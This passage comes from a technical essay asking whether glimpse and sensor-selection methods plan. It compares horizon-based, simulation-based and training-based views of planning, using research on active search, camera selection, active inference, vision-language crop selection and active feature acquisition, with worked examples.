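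Ahmad and Yu compared C-DAC with two other rules on a search with three locations. One was the one-step rule of Najemnik and Geisler's ideal searcher, which did so badly that they left it out of the performance comparison. This rule often produces ties. Suppose each look gives the correct reading nine times in ten, and the three locations hold the target with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Looking at either of the first two gives a 72% chance of naming the right location afterwards, so the two tie. Once one location is very likely, no single look can change the best guess, and all three tie. Two readings against that location might change it, but a one-step rule can't take that into account. The set-up made this problem worse because the searcher could only name the location it was looking at. It could be nearly certain of a location and still have no reason, under this rule, to move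 there.

The other rule was infomax, which minimises uncertainty added up over all future steps. Infomax is therefore far-sighted too, and differs from C-DAC in what it adds up. When moving the gaze carried no penalty, the two rules performed about equally well. When each move carried a penalty of 0.2, C-DAC made markedly fewer moves and finished slightly sooner. Accuracy was similar because Ahmad and Yu had chosen infomax's stopping threshold to match. Infomax could not adapt to the penalty because its score doesn't include it.

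In a harder version, the searcher could also look at points between the locations, from which it saw the nearby locations less clearly. C-DAC now did better than infomax even when there was no penalty for moving, while infomax looked only at the midpoints. On the horizon view, both methods plan, but infomax plans for the wrong goal.

### Greedy over cameras, far-sighted over time

"Greedy" can also describe how a selector builds a set of sensors to use at the same time. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, studied a surveillance system with $N$ cameras that can use only $K$ of them at each time step. There are 165 ways to choose three cameras out of eleven. Their method avoids comparing them all by picking one camera at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most value to those already picked, which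 takes 11 + 10 + 9 = 30 evaluations. This selection is greedy, but it still looks ahead in time, because the value each camera adds is its effect on expected reward over ten time steps.

Satsangi and colleagues compared greedy and exhaustive camera selection, planning either one or ten steps ahead. With three of eleven cameras in use, greedy selection made the ten-step planner about nine times faster with almost no loss of reward. Planning only one step ahead reduced reward with both selection methods, though the loss was modest when there were few cameras and people. The experiments support the method better than its theoretical guarantee does. Under diminishing returns and some further conditions, the greedy planner is guaranteed at least $(1-1/e)^{2t}$ of the best value over $t$ steps, which is about 0.01% for ten steps.

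A one-step policy tends to select the camera covering the place where a person probably is. Once a ten-step policy has a good estimate of her position, it also checks the places she might go next, so it finds her sooner when she moves. In simulations with ten cells and one person, the longer horizon helped only slightly when she stayed in the same cell 90% of the time, and more when she moved more often.

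In another simulation, the system could use its cameras at only 15 of 50 time steps, and the two policies differed only in planning depth. The one-step policy used up all 15 as quickly as possible, while the far-sighted policy saved them for moments when the person's location was very uncertain.

### Can a lookup table plan?

Satsangi and colleagues compute the far-sighted policy in these experiments before tracking begins, because the system has only a fraction of a second to choose its cameras. *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Classification and Pose Estimation* (Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues, 2014) also computes a policy in advance, for a robot that moves a depth camera around an object to decide whether it is a certain bottle and which way it is facing. The policy is then "used as a lookup table", which makes each decision instantaneous.

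The main objection to the horizon view is that such a table meets the criterion. The robot's choice of view reflects the value of later views, but the robot evaluates no later view when it chooses. For the shelf, the table needs only two entries, the middle pair for when one look is left and the left half for when two are left. It seems odd to say that this table plans. The program that computed the entries did the planning earlier, and somebody could have found the same entries by trial and error, without any planning.

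Those who hold the horizon view can reply that behaviour matters most for prediction and design. To predict whether a robot will take a context glimpse or save its cameras for later, we need to know how far ahead it looks when choosing. A table and a search tree that always make the same choices will succeed and fail on the same problems. For a designer, they differ mainly in speed and storage, and the more important decision is whether a longer horizon is worth having.

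Atanasov and colleagues could answer that question from behaviour alone. In simulated scenes, their far-sighted policy did somewhat better than a greedy rule based on information, but not significantly so. Its main advantage was in when it stopped. If the object was probably clutter, the policy stopped early because making sure would have taken too many views, each of which carried a penalty. The greedy rule continued until one hypothesis reached 60%. Atanasov and colleagues had set that threshold by hand, so a greedy rule with a better stopping criterion might have closed some of the gap.

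The reply is weaker for situations that the table's makers did not prepare for. Vogel and Murphy describe a robot that has learned to look for the big object before the small one. This is right on average, but if the robot has been tracking the small object and already knows roughly where it is, it should look there directly. A stored policy may have no good entry for that belief, while a robot that builds a new search tree from its current belief can work out where to look. A defender of the horizon view can say that this difference also shows up in behaviour, since the table fails the criterion in the unusual case. But then a selector plans only over some range of situations, and watching it in familiar ones doesn't show how wide that range is. So even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to ask whether the selector simulates later glimpses when it chooses.

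## The view that planning requires simulating glimpses not yet taken

On the simulation view, a selector plans only if, while choosing, it works out what later glimpses might show and uses the results to choose. The lookup table for the shelf fails this test because using it only involves retrieving a stored choice. A program that builds a search tree from its current belief passes, even if it makes the same choice as the table.

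The view starts from a definition of planning that Hoppe and Rothkopf take from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Under this definition, planning involves considering possible futures, which means a system has to generate them, compare them and use the comparison to act. Software that only predicts the next frame of a video isn't planning, because it doesn't use its predictions to choose an action. Rothkopf and Hayhoe apply the definition to gaze. They argue that planned gaze needs an internal model, partly because vision, eye movements and body movements have different delays, so a walker has to predict the world seconds ahead.

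Read literally, the definition also covers greedy selection, which simulates one glimpse. The disagreement with the horizon view is about what comes after the first simulated glimpse. To plan two steps ahead, a selector must simulate one glimpse, then a second that depends on what the first showed.

### Simulating before the choice

Sutton and Barto, in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, also define planning more broadly, as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. Their Dyna-Q program learns its way through a maze of 47 squares. It keeps one table of what each move led to and another of how valuable each move is. After every real move, it simulates some earlier moves, chosen at random, by looking up what followed them and revising their values as if it had just made them again. To choose a real move, it usually takes the one with the highest stored value.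 Without simulated moves, the program needed about 25 runs through the maze to get close to its best performance. With five simulated moves per real one it needed about five, and with fifty it needed about three.

Dyna-Q counts as planning under the broader definition, although it simulates nothing when it chooses an action. A glimpse selector could rehearse searches between images in the same way. It is reasonable to call this planning, since someone who works out a route in the evening and follows it the next morning has planned it. But the broader definition depends on how the policy was produced, whereas the simulation view depends on what happens when the selector uses it. The difference matters in situations that the rehearsals did not cover, such as when Vogel and Murphy's robot already knows roughly where the small object is.

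### What the internal model has to supply

A selector that plans several glimpses ahead has to predict what a glimpse would show under each hypothesis, how that would change its belief, and which glimpse would then be best. The example with patches A, B and C is small enough to work through by hand. The image has eight equally likely states, because the answer may be in A or B, the answer may be 0 or 1, and the coin flip in the other patch may be 0 or 1.

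C would indicate A in four of the eight states and B in the other four, so each result has a probability of one half. If C indicated A, the four states in which A has the answer would remain, and the answer would be 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. A greedy selector stops here, but a selector with a planning depth of two also compares the next glimpses from this new belief. Looking at A would separate the 0s from the 1s and looking at B would not, so the selector would look at A. The other branch is the same with A and B swapped, so C has a value of 100%.

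Mistakes in the model lead to mistakes in the plan. Suppose the selector's model assigns probability $e$ to C indicating the wrong patch. Looking at C and then at the patch it indicates has an expected accuracy of $1-e/2$ under this model. If the model treats C as no better than chance, $e$ is one half and the expected accuracy is 75%, which the selector could get from A alone. With any penalty for looking, the selector will look at A and stop, so it will never collect evidence that C is actually reliable.

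Sutton and Barto show the same problem in another maze, where a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q never found it, because its model still had a barrier there and more simulation only made the program less likely to try that route. A version that gave extra value to moves it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. Optimistic errors are easier to correct, because acting on them shows that the expected reward isn't there.

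The model can sample possible observations instead of listing them all. For a roll of a dozen dice, a distribution model gives the probability of each total, while a sample model simulates one roll and returns its total. Sutton and Barto point out that a sample model is often much easier to build. A glimpse selector with a sample model can simulate many possible continuations of glimpses and results, called rollouts, and average their outcomes.

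### Beliefs about future beliefs

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of simulation. It uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing a single quantity, free energy. An agent compares future actions by their expected free energy, which is lower for actions that lead to preferred results or provide information. Most earlier applications compared fixed lists of actions, but Friston and colleagues use a branching search, in which the agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would do next. They call an agent sophisticated if it has beliefs about its own future beliefs.

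*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) splits the score into the value of the result, the information gained and the value of later actions. For a scene that doesn't change, in the notation used so far, this becomes

$$G(b,g)=\sum_o p(o\mid g,b)\Big[C(o)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{g,o}\,\|\,b)+\sum_{g'}q(g'\mid b_{g,o})\,G(b_{g,o},g')\Big].$$

Here $C(o)$ is the cost of observing $o$, which is high for unwelcome observations. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the observation would move the belief, and its average over observations is the information gain. The last term applies the same formula to the next glimpse $g'$, and so on up to the horizon. The internal model has to supply the predicted probability of each observation, $p(o\mid g,b)$, the belief that would follow, $b_{g,o}$, and the probability that the agent would then choose $g'$, $q(g'\mid b_{g,o})$.

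This recursion has the same structure as the earlier one for $V_h$, but it averages over the next glimpses the agent might take, with more weight on the better ones, instead of using only the best. Friston and colleagues note that if the agent always takes the best action, their scheme reduces to a known form of planning over beliefs, with expected free energy as the score.

They tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One upper arm held a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue in the lower arm showed which was which with 95% reliability. The rat started in the middle and had two moves per trial. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, so over 32 trials the rat could learn to do without the cue. With a horizon of two moves, it went to the cue first until trial 16. With a horizon of one, it also went to the cue first, though less confidently,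 and stopped doing so at trial 10. Even with the shorter horizon, the rat didn't need to simulate the second move to find the cue attractive, because the score for each move included the information it would provide.

When Friston and colleagues made the cue's location mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1, the rat with a horizon of two still went there, and at trial 12 it switched to going straight for the reward. The rat with a horizon of one stayed in the middle and learned nothing. Knowing which of two arms holds the reward is worth at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 in the same units, so the information alone can't offset the penalty. The visit is worthwhile only if the rat also simulates the second move, in which it collects the reward. A visit to a context glimpse is therefore better evidence of simulation when the penalty for the visit exceeds the value of its information.

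A search like this grows quickly, so Friston and colleagues abandon any branch whose probability falls below 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that such a search can miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. Context glimpses are especially vulnerable. If C indicated one of 20 patches, each result would have a probability of 1/20, so a strict threshold of 1/16 would cut off every branch after C and remove all the value C gets from later glimpses. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper, 2026) describes a search that saves computation by sampling instead, and uses expected free energy to value the points where the search stops.

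### Trying out crops of very large images

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, lose small details when software shrinks a large image to fit their input size. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) treat choosing crops as a series of experiments. Their method, FOVEA, improves the crops an existing model proposes and requires no further training.

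A crop is useful only if it contains the target and shows it in enough detail. Let $p_t(x)$ be the current probability density for the target being at $x$, and let $\phi(d)$ be the probability that crop $d$ shows enough detail. The score is coverage times resolution:

$$J_t(d)=\left(\int_{x\in d}p_t(x)\,dx\right)\phi(d).$$

Liu and colleagues derive this score from the expected information about the answer. They assume that the model can read the answer perfectly whenever a crop shows it clearly, that it can detect when a crop doesn't, and that the target's location gives no information about the answer. The information gain is then roughly $J_t(d)$ times the current uncertainty about the answer. Since that uncertainty is the same for every crop, the crop with the highest $J_t$ is also the most informative.

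Suppose some small print is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares of an image. At a planning depth of one, a view of the whole image (a context glimpse) scores only 0.01, because it certainly contains the print but has, say, a 1% chance of making it legible. A zoom into a random square also scores 0.01, because it would make the print legible but has only a 1% chance of containing it. But if the wide view shows where the print is without making it legible, taking that view and then zooming in is almost certain to succeed. Liu and colleagues call this an "information cliff" and give it as a reason for looking ahead.

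In practice, FOVEA chooses crops without calculating $J_t$. The model receives a shrunken version of the whole image and proposes a crop. FOVEA adds two versions of this crop, at 0.8 and 1.5 times its size. It then prompts the model three times per crop to judge whether the crop contains enough to answer the question. The greedy version picks the crop with the most yes answers. In a check on 50 questions, the model answered yes 63% of the time for crops from regions that people had marked as relevant, and 19% of the time for misleading or random ones.

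The lookahead version shows the model each candidate crop and asks for its next move. If the next move is another crop, FOVEA makes larger and smaller versions of it, asks the same yes-or-no question about each, and uses the average result as the original candidate's score. A crop that doesn't answer the question can therefore be selected because it leads to one that does. If the model proposes no valid next crop, the candidate scores zero.

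Liu and colleagues compared these methods on 150 questions about very large remote-sensing images, whose targets are often almost invisible when the image is shrunk. The baseline was a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with the use of tools such as cropping and object detection, and uses the model's proposed crops unchanged. A fourth method, MCMC refinement, randomly moves and resizes a crop up to six times, mostly keeping changes that don't lower the crop's yes-or-no score. All four used Qwen3-VL-30B.

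| Method | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 45.1% | 46,500 | 300 |
| FOVEA, greedy | 47.6% | 301,900 | 3,100 |
| FOVEA, MCMC refinement | 51.4% | 359,300 | 4,000 |
| FOVEA, lookahead | 54.7% | 441,400 | 17,500 |

Lookahead beat the ReAct agent by 9.6 points and the greedy version by 7.1, but it is hard to say how much of this came from looking ahead. MCMC refinement is also greedy in the sense used here, because it scores each crop only by what that crop shows, but it gained 3.8 points over the greedy version just by trying more crops. Lookahead beat MCMC refinement by the remaining 3.3 points, or about five questions out of 150, and used more than four times as many output tokens. On a subset of 50 questions, every FOVEA method did better with more computation, so some of lookahead's advantage may come from computation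 alone.

The paper's main results do not test lookahead because Liu and colleagues used the greedy version, which requires less computation. The greedy version averaged 77.7% on general benchmarks of fine detail, search and spatial reasoning, compared with 75.1% for the ReAct agent.

### Does FOVEA simulate glimpses?

FOVEA's lookahead generates possible continuations and compares them to choose where to look. It cuts each candidate crop, and the crops that might follow it, out of the real image and shows them to the model, rather than predicting what they would contain. Only the sequence is hypothetical, since the agent may not end up choosing these glimpses. Software can do this because it already has the whole image and trying out a crop takes only computation. An eye can't try out a fixation without making it, and a robot can't see inside a closed cupboard before deciding whether to open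 it.

On a strict reading of the simulation view, FOVEA searches through glimpses it has already taken. It doesn't need to average over what a crop might show, because it can look at the crop. The experiment is evidence that trying out continuations helps, but it doesn't show that a vision-language model can predict unseen glimpses well enough to plan with them.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues tested whether the model can update its belief. They divided each of the 150 images into a grid of nine squares and asked the model where the target was, before and after showing it a detailed crop. After a crop of the wrong region, the probability the model gave to that region fell almost to zero, and the probability it gave to the right region rose. A simulating selector needs this kind of update. The model made it after seeing a real crop, but a planner would also have to make it from an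 observation it had only predicted.

Generating candidates was a more immediate problem. FOVEA answered 25 of 50 test questions wrongly, and in all 25 the right region was never among the crops it considered. Planning further ahead can't help if the search never includes the right glimpse. Starting from nine proposals instead of one reduced these cases to seven, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%. In 13 of the remaining failures, FOVEA selected a relevant crop and the model still answered wrongly. On the 150 remote-sensing questions, accuracy was only 68% even with crops chosen by people.

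### Having a model and consulting it

The simulation view separates selectors that use an internal model from those that don't. One objection is that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model, so the view may fail to distinguish between capable selectors. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where every state is reachable from every other and transition probabilities don't change. The agent must follow a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

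The agent must also be competent at a wide range of goals. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, where $n$ is greater than 1, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

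$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 51, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. Longer goals give a more accurate estimate.

The proof gives the agent choices between two goals. For example, if a drawer opens on 30% of pulls, the agent can press a red button and then succeed if the drawer opens at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. Blue has the better odds (62%) when $k$ is 2, and red has the better odds (65%) when $k$ is 3. An agent that always picks the better odds therefore switches from blue to red between 2 and 3, so we can infer from the switch that the drawer opens on roughly 30% of pulls. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent need not contain such a model if its goals all concern the very next state.

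The theorem doesn't apply directly to glimpses, because a glimpse selector can't see the full state of the scene. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the recovered model describes how actions change the world. Looking at a still image doesn't change the image, so a selector needs an observation model. In the proof, the best agent acts at random after its first choice and ignores its observations. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concern observations instead of the underlying state, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world.

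One way around this is to treat the record of past glimpses as the state, as some work on feature acquisition does. The probability of moving from one record to the next is then the probability of what a glimpse will show. But the theorem requires that the selector be able to return to an earlier record, and it can't do so within a single image because it can't undo a glimpse. It could return if it could start again on a new image, but it would still need to be competent at goals such as getting a 1 from patch A in at most three of the next ten images. A selector that has only learned to answer questions about images may not be able to do this.

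Where the theorem does apply, it shows that an agent has a model but not that the agent uses it, as Richens and colleagues state. Their procedure relies only on the agent's choices. It would therefore recover the same model from a search program and from a lookup table that always made the same choices, even though only the search program would use the model to choose.

This difference matters when the observation model changes. Suppose somebody swaps the labels on C, so that it indicates A when B has the answer, and then corrects the search program's observation model. On its next search, the program will look at C and then at the right patch. The correction doesn't help a lookup table computed before the swap, because the table doesn't use the model. Until somebody recomputes its entries, the table will keep sending the search from C to the coin-flip patch, and the search will be right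 only half the time.

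## The view that training on whole sequences of glimpses is enough

On the training view, a selector plans if early glimpses were judged during training by how the whole sequence turned out, because the lookahead was done then. Choosing a glimpse afterwards may take only one pass through a neural network. A selector that uses a lookup table for the shelf also plans on this view. It simulates nothing when it consults the table, but whoever filled in the table chose the first look for the sake of the second.

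This view is more permissive than Sutton and Barto's broad definition of planning, which covers Dyna-Q's rehearsals because they use a model. Training on whole sequences doesn't need a model of what a glimpse would show, because the selector tries sequences on thousands of training images and gets the results from the images themselves. Training then makes choices more likely if they tend to lead to right answers.

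### Who calls this planning

Research on feature acquisition mostly follows this usage. Aronsson and colleagues treat every method in their survey as approximating the value of looking ahead to the last possible feature. They apply the term "non-myopic" both to methods that estimate this value online, from the current belief, and to methods that estimate it offline, before the selector is given a particular case. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani even assign a planning depth to trained policies. They give two reinforcement-learning methods the full depth, $h=B$, because the training maximises the return over a complete sequence. In their own method, planning depth affects only the training, and the trained selector runs the same way at any depth.

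Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, argued that a network without an explicit model can behave like a planner. They distinguish foresight, an effect, from explicit look-ahead, a mechanism. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, and they propose defining planning by behaviour rather than mechanism. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

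This supports the training view less directly than it seems to. Guez and colleagues judge planning by a network's behaviour and treat training only as a way to produce that behaviour, so a network that went through the same training but learned nothing useful wouldn't qualify as planning. Whether training on whole sequences produces foresight depends on how well it passes credit back to the early glimpses.

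### How a context glimpse earns credit

Credit assignment is how training passes a later success or failure back to the glimpses that led to it. In the example with patches A, B and C, suppose the selector has two glimpses and the reward for each is the accuracy it adds. If it starts with A, the first reward is 0.25 and the second is 0. If it starts with C, the first reward is 0, and looking at the patch C indicates then brings a reward of 0.5. If training credits each glimpse only with its own reward, C never gets any credit and the selector never learns to use it.

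Reinforcement learning usually credits a glimpse with both its immediate reward and later ones, multiplying each later reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

| First glimpse | Reward measure | Reward at once | Reward one glimpse later | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy | 0.25 | 0 | $0.25$ |
| C | Accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | $0.5\gamma$ |
| A | Bits | 0.189 | 0.311 | $0.189+0.311\gamma$ |
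| C | Bits | 0 | 1 | $\gamma$ |

With rewards in accuracy, C has the higher discounted return when $0.5\gamma>0.25$, so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.5. With rewards in bits, C has the higher return when $\gamma>0.189+0.311\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.27. A discount of 0 makes the selector greedy. At a discount of 1, the gains along a sequence add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, so rewarding every gain is equivalent to rewarding the final result.

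With $n$ patches, starting with one of them earns only $1/(2n)$, so C has the higher discounted return when $\gamma$ exceeds $1/n$, a threshold that falls as $n$ grows. A longer delay raises the threshold. If C's reward of 0.5 came $d$ glimpses later and A's 0.25 still came at once, C would need $\gamma^d>0.5$. The two reinforcement-learning methods that Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani tested used discount factors of 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, C would still have the higher return if its reward came 13 glimpses later, so the discount is unlikely to be the problem in short searches.

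The choice of reward can do more damage. A single reward at the end of a long sequence gives little information to train on, so some methods add rewards along the way. Aronsson and colleagues warn that these can make a policy more myopic. They describe one method, Opportunistic Learning, that rewards a feature for how far it moves the predicted probabilities, divided by its cost. In the example, A moves the probability of one answer from 50% to 75%, and the second glimpse moves it either up to 100% or back down to 50%. Both second moves earn the same reward, although one leaves the probability where it started. Starting with A therefore earns 50 points in total. Starting with C also earns 50, all from the second glimpse. The two totals are equal at a discount factor of 1, and A earns more at any lower factor, even though only C always leads to a certain answer.

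### Reinforcing sequences that end well

The most direct way to train on whole sequences is to try many and reinforce the choices in those that end well. Mnih, Heess and colleagues did this with the Recurrent Attention Model in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). The network takes in a small patch of an image, sharp in the middle and blurrier further out, and combines it with a memory of earlier patches. One part of the network then outputs a location, and the next glimpse is taken at a random point near it. After a fixed number of glimpses, another part classifies the object. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

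Nobody can differentiate this reward with respect to a location that the network picked at random. Mnih and colleagues instead used a rule called REINFORCE, which needs only the probability of each choice. Over $M$ sequences of $T$ glimpses, it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(g^i_t\mid\psi^i_t)\,\big(R^i-v^i_t\big).$$

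Here $\pi_\theta(g^i_t\mid\psi^i_t)$ is the probability of the glimpse that the network chose, given its record so far, and $R^i$ is the reward at the end of the sequence. The baseline $v^i_t$ is the reward the network had learned to expect at that point. Training makes every glimpse in a sequence more likely if the sequence ended better than expected and less likely if it ended worse, so an early glimpse gets credit for a later success.

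In the example with A, B and C, this credit takes a while to reach C. Suppose an untrained selector picks both glimpses at random but always gives the best answer for what it has seen. If it starts with C, its second glimpse lands on the indicated patch half the time, so its accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Starting with A or B gives the same accuracy, so C has no advantage until the selector has learned to follow it. Training can teach the selector to follow C straight away, because after C the indicated patch gives the right answer every time and the other patch only half the time. Once the selector follows C more than half the time, starting with C becomes the better choice.

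However, single sequences are a noisy guide. Suppose the selector now follows C 60% of the time, so starting with C is right 80% of the time and starting with A 75%. Because each sequence is scored only as right or wrong, it takes about 140 sequences of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to five points, which is as large as the difference itself. If the selector drifts towards A in the meantime, it will seldom try C and will get little training in following it.

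The baseline reduces this noise without changing the average update. Without it, every right answer after A makes A more likely, even if A is no better than the alternatives. With a baseline of 0.75, a right answer counts as +0.25 and a wrong one as −0.75, and these cancel out over many sequences starting with A. Some noise remains, however. Mnih and colleagues found it hard to train a network that chose from a fixed list of more than 25 locations.

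Mnih and colleagues tested the model on 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using 8×8-pixel glimpses. A single random glimpse gave an error rate of 42.85%. The trained model got 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six. They presented training on the whole sequence as an alternative to greedy selection, but these figures don't compare the two. More glimpses would also help a greedy selector, so the experiment doesn't show that the early glimpses made the later ones more useful.

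### Working backwards from the last glimpse

In the example, the selector has to learn what to do after C before it can learn to choose C. *BRiG-AFA* builds this order into the training. It first trains a network to predict the label from any subset of the features, and then freezes it. Next it trains a series of networks to estimate the final loss, one for each number of glimpses left. Let $\psi$ be the record so far and $\psi'$ the record after adding glimpse $g$ and its result. With $r$ glimpses left, the estimated loss $L_r$ from taking $g$ next is

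$$L_1(\psi,g)\approx\mathbb E\big[\text{loss of the answer given }\psi'\big],$$

$$L_r(\psi,g)\approx\mathbb E\Big[\min_{g'}L_{r-1}(\psi',g')\Big].$$

This is the recursion for $V_h$ from earlier, with losses to minimise and no option of stopping early, but the method needs no observation model to average over results. The training data contain the value of every feature, so the method reveals the value of $g$ in each training example and takes the lowest loss that the previous network predicts from there. A network fitted to many such losses by squared error learns their average. For the first glimpse, the training also runs the rest of the sequence with the networks already fitted and records the final loss.

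Suppose the loss for A, B and C is the chance of a wrong answer. (*BRiG-AFA* uses the logarithmic loss, which ranks the glimpses the same way here.) With one glimpse left and nothing seen, the first network learns a loss of 25% for A and for B and 50% for C. If C has already indicated A, it learns 0% for A and 50% for B. The second network is trained on the lowest of these losses after each result, and it learns 0% for C and 25% for A. The selector then starts with C when it has two glimpses and with A or B when it has one. It doesn't compute what C might show, because the second network has already learned the average loss over C's possible results.

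The study compares its full method with a selector that applies the one-glimpse network at every step. Both use the same predictor and differ only in how far ahead their training reached. In a small context task modelled on CUBE-NM, the full method was right 68.95% of the time with two glimpses, against 64.11% for the one-step version. The largest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, where the selector could choose from 20 pixels. With four pixels, the full method reached 49.78% accuracy and the one-step version 39.58%. By 16 pixels the gap had shrunk to 0.16 percentage points, because both selectors had then revealed most of the 20 pixels.

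The one-step version was a weak baseline on Fashion-MNIST. Averaged over five budgets, its accuracy was 52.57%, barely above the 52.40% from picking pixels at random. The full method averaged 56.07%. The experiment shows that longer training targets improved this selector, but a better one-step selector might have come closer to the full method.

On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 features, the full method did worse than the one-step version at small budgets, by 0.78 points with two features and 0.98 with four, but better by 0.93 points with both eight and sixteen. *BRiG-AFA* suggests that errors build up because each network learns from the estimates of the one before. Taking the minimum makes this worse, since the lowest of dozens of noisy estimates is often too low. But the chain of networks is longest at a budget of sixteen, so accumulated error alone should produce the opposite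 pattern. The pattern may be partly chance, since there were only three training runs and the margins of error were as large as the differences at two of the four budgets.

### Gradients through a softened sequence

Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's method, NM-PPG (non-myopic pathwise policy gradients), avoids both the noise of REINFORCE and the chain of separate networks. It also relies on complete training data. When the selector picks a feature, the training program already has its value, so the only thing that prevents ordinary differentiation is the choice itself, which is all or nothing. NM-PPG replaces the choice with a set of weights. The selector might take 0.7 of C, 0.2 of A and 0.1 of B. If $\tilde m_t$ records how much of each feature the selector has after $t$ steps and $\tilde r_t$ holds the new weights, then for each feature

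$$\tilde m_{t+1}=\tilde m_t+(1-\tilde m_t)\,\tilde r_t.$$

The final loss now varies smoothly with the first choice. Putting slightly more weight on C gives the selector a clearer reading of C, which shifts its second choice towards the right patch and lowers the loss. Differentiation traces these effects back from the loss to the first choice. A single backward pass credits every choice in the sequence for all its later effects, so the computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence. It would grow quadratically if a separate calculation started from every step.

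Softening could teach a selector to rely on fractions of features, which it can't acquire in practice. NM-PPG therefore takes whole features when it runs a sequence forward in training and uses the softened version only to compute the derivatives. This makes the derivatives less noisy but slightly wrong on average. A temperature controls the softness, and training lowers it from 0.8 to 0.02 in five stages. If two features have scores of 1 and 0.5 after random noise is added, their weights are about 65% and 35% at the highest temperature and practically 100% and 0% at the lowest.

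Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani measured gradient noise by repeatedly computing the gradient for the same selector at various points in training. On five datasets, their method's gradients varied much less than those of REINFORCE, with or without a baseline. According to their theory, the method is least stable when the selector is undecided about several choices in a row and each choice depends strongly on what the earlier ones revealed. An untrained selector facing a context glimpse is in this position, since it should learn to respond strongly to the context but hasn't yet settled on doing so. Training therefore starts at a high temperature. It also rewards the selector for not committing to one choice too early, and removing that reward did the most harm on the CUBE-NM tasks with a hard budget.

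The tests of NM-PPG used 12 datasets, four of them synthetic tasks built around context features. The score is the area under the curve of performance against cost, scaled so that higher is better. GDFS is a greedy method that also softens its choices but differentiates through only one step. GSMRL uses reinforcement learning on whole sequences.

| Datasets | Budget | NM-PPG | GDFS | GSMRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
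| Synthetic (4) | Hard | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.664 |
| Real (8) | Hard | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Synthetic (4) | Soft | 0.894 | 0.664 | 0.895 |
| Real (8) | Soft | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.687 |

Across all 12 datasets, NM-PPG had the highest average of the eight methods tested, with 0.682 for hard budgets and 0.768 for soft ones. Its lead over GDFS was large on the synthetic tasks but almost vanished on real data with a hard budget, where GDFS did slightly better on three of the eight datasets. The soft-budget lead is harder to interpret, because NM-PPG learned when to stop, while GDFS stopped when its uncertainty fell below a threshold the experimenters added. GSMRL matched NM-PPG on the small synthetic tasks but fell behind on images with 784 pixels to choose from, where noisy gradients should matter most.

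The order in which the selectors acquired features is more informative than the averages. On CUBE-NM, NM-PPG acquired the low-cost context features first and then features from the block they indicated, while GDFS followed nearly the same order whatever the context. On a breast-cancer dataset, NM-PPG always started with the activity of one gene and chose the next measurement based on its value. It reached about 68% accuracy, against 57% for GDFS at a similar acquisition cost. The evidence from a diabetes dataset is weaker. NM-PPG started with the patient's age and then chose a blood-fat test for only some patients, while GDFS started with the blood test. But GDFS treats all features as having the same cost, so it couldn't account for age's low cost. Age also predicts diabetes by itself, so a greedy selector that accounted for costs might have started with it too.

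### What the training leaves behind

The main objection to the training view is that the selector may have learned a habit, even though its training may have accounted for later choices. When NM-PPG chooses a feature, a network with two hidden layers scores every option and the selector takes the one with the highest score. If somebody swapped the labels on C, a selector trained by any of these three methods would fail just as the lookup table did, until it had more training.

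A defender of the training view can reply that these selectors are more flexible than the word "habit" suggests. *BRiG-AFA* picks the network based on the number of glimpses left, so it changes its first glimpse to suit the budget without simulating anything. Similarly, if the reliability of C varied across training images and the selector received it as an input, the selector could learn to ignore C when C was unreliable.

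However, the two-entry table for the shelf also responds to the number of looks left, and that didn't make it seem more like a planner. Training can prepare a selector only for changes that somebody thought to include. *BRiG-AFA* has no network for budgets larger than the largest it was trained on, and it assumes that all features cost the same. A search program could use a new budget or new feature costs as soon as it received them.

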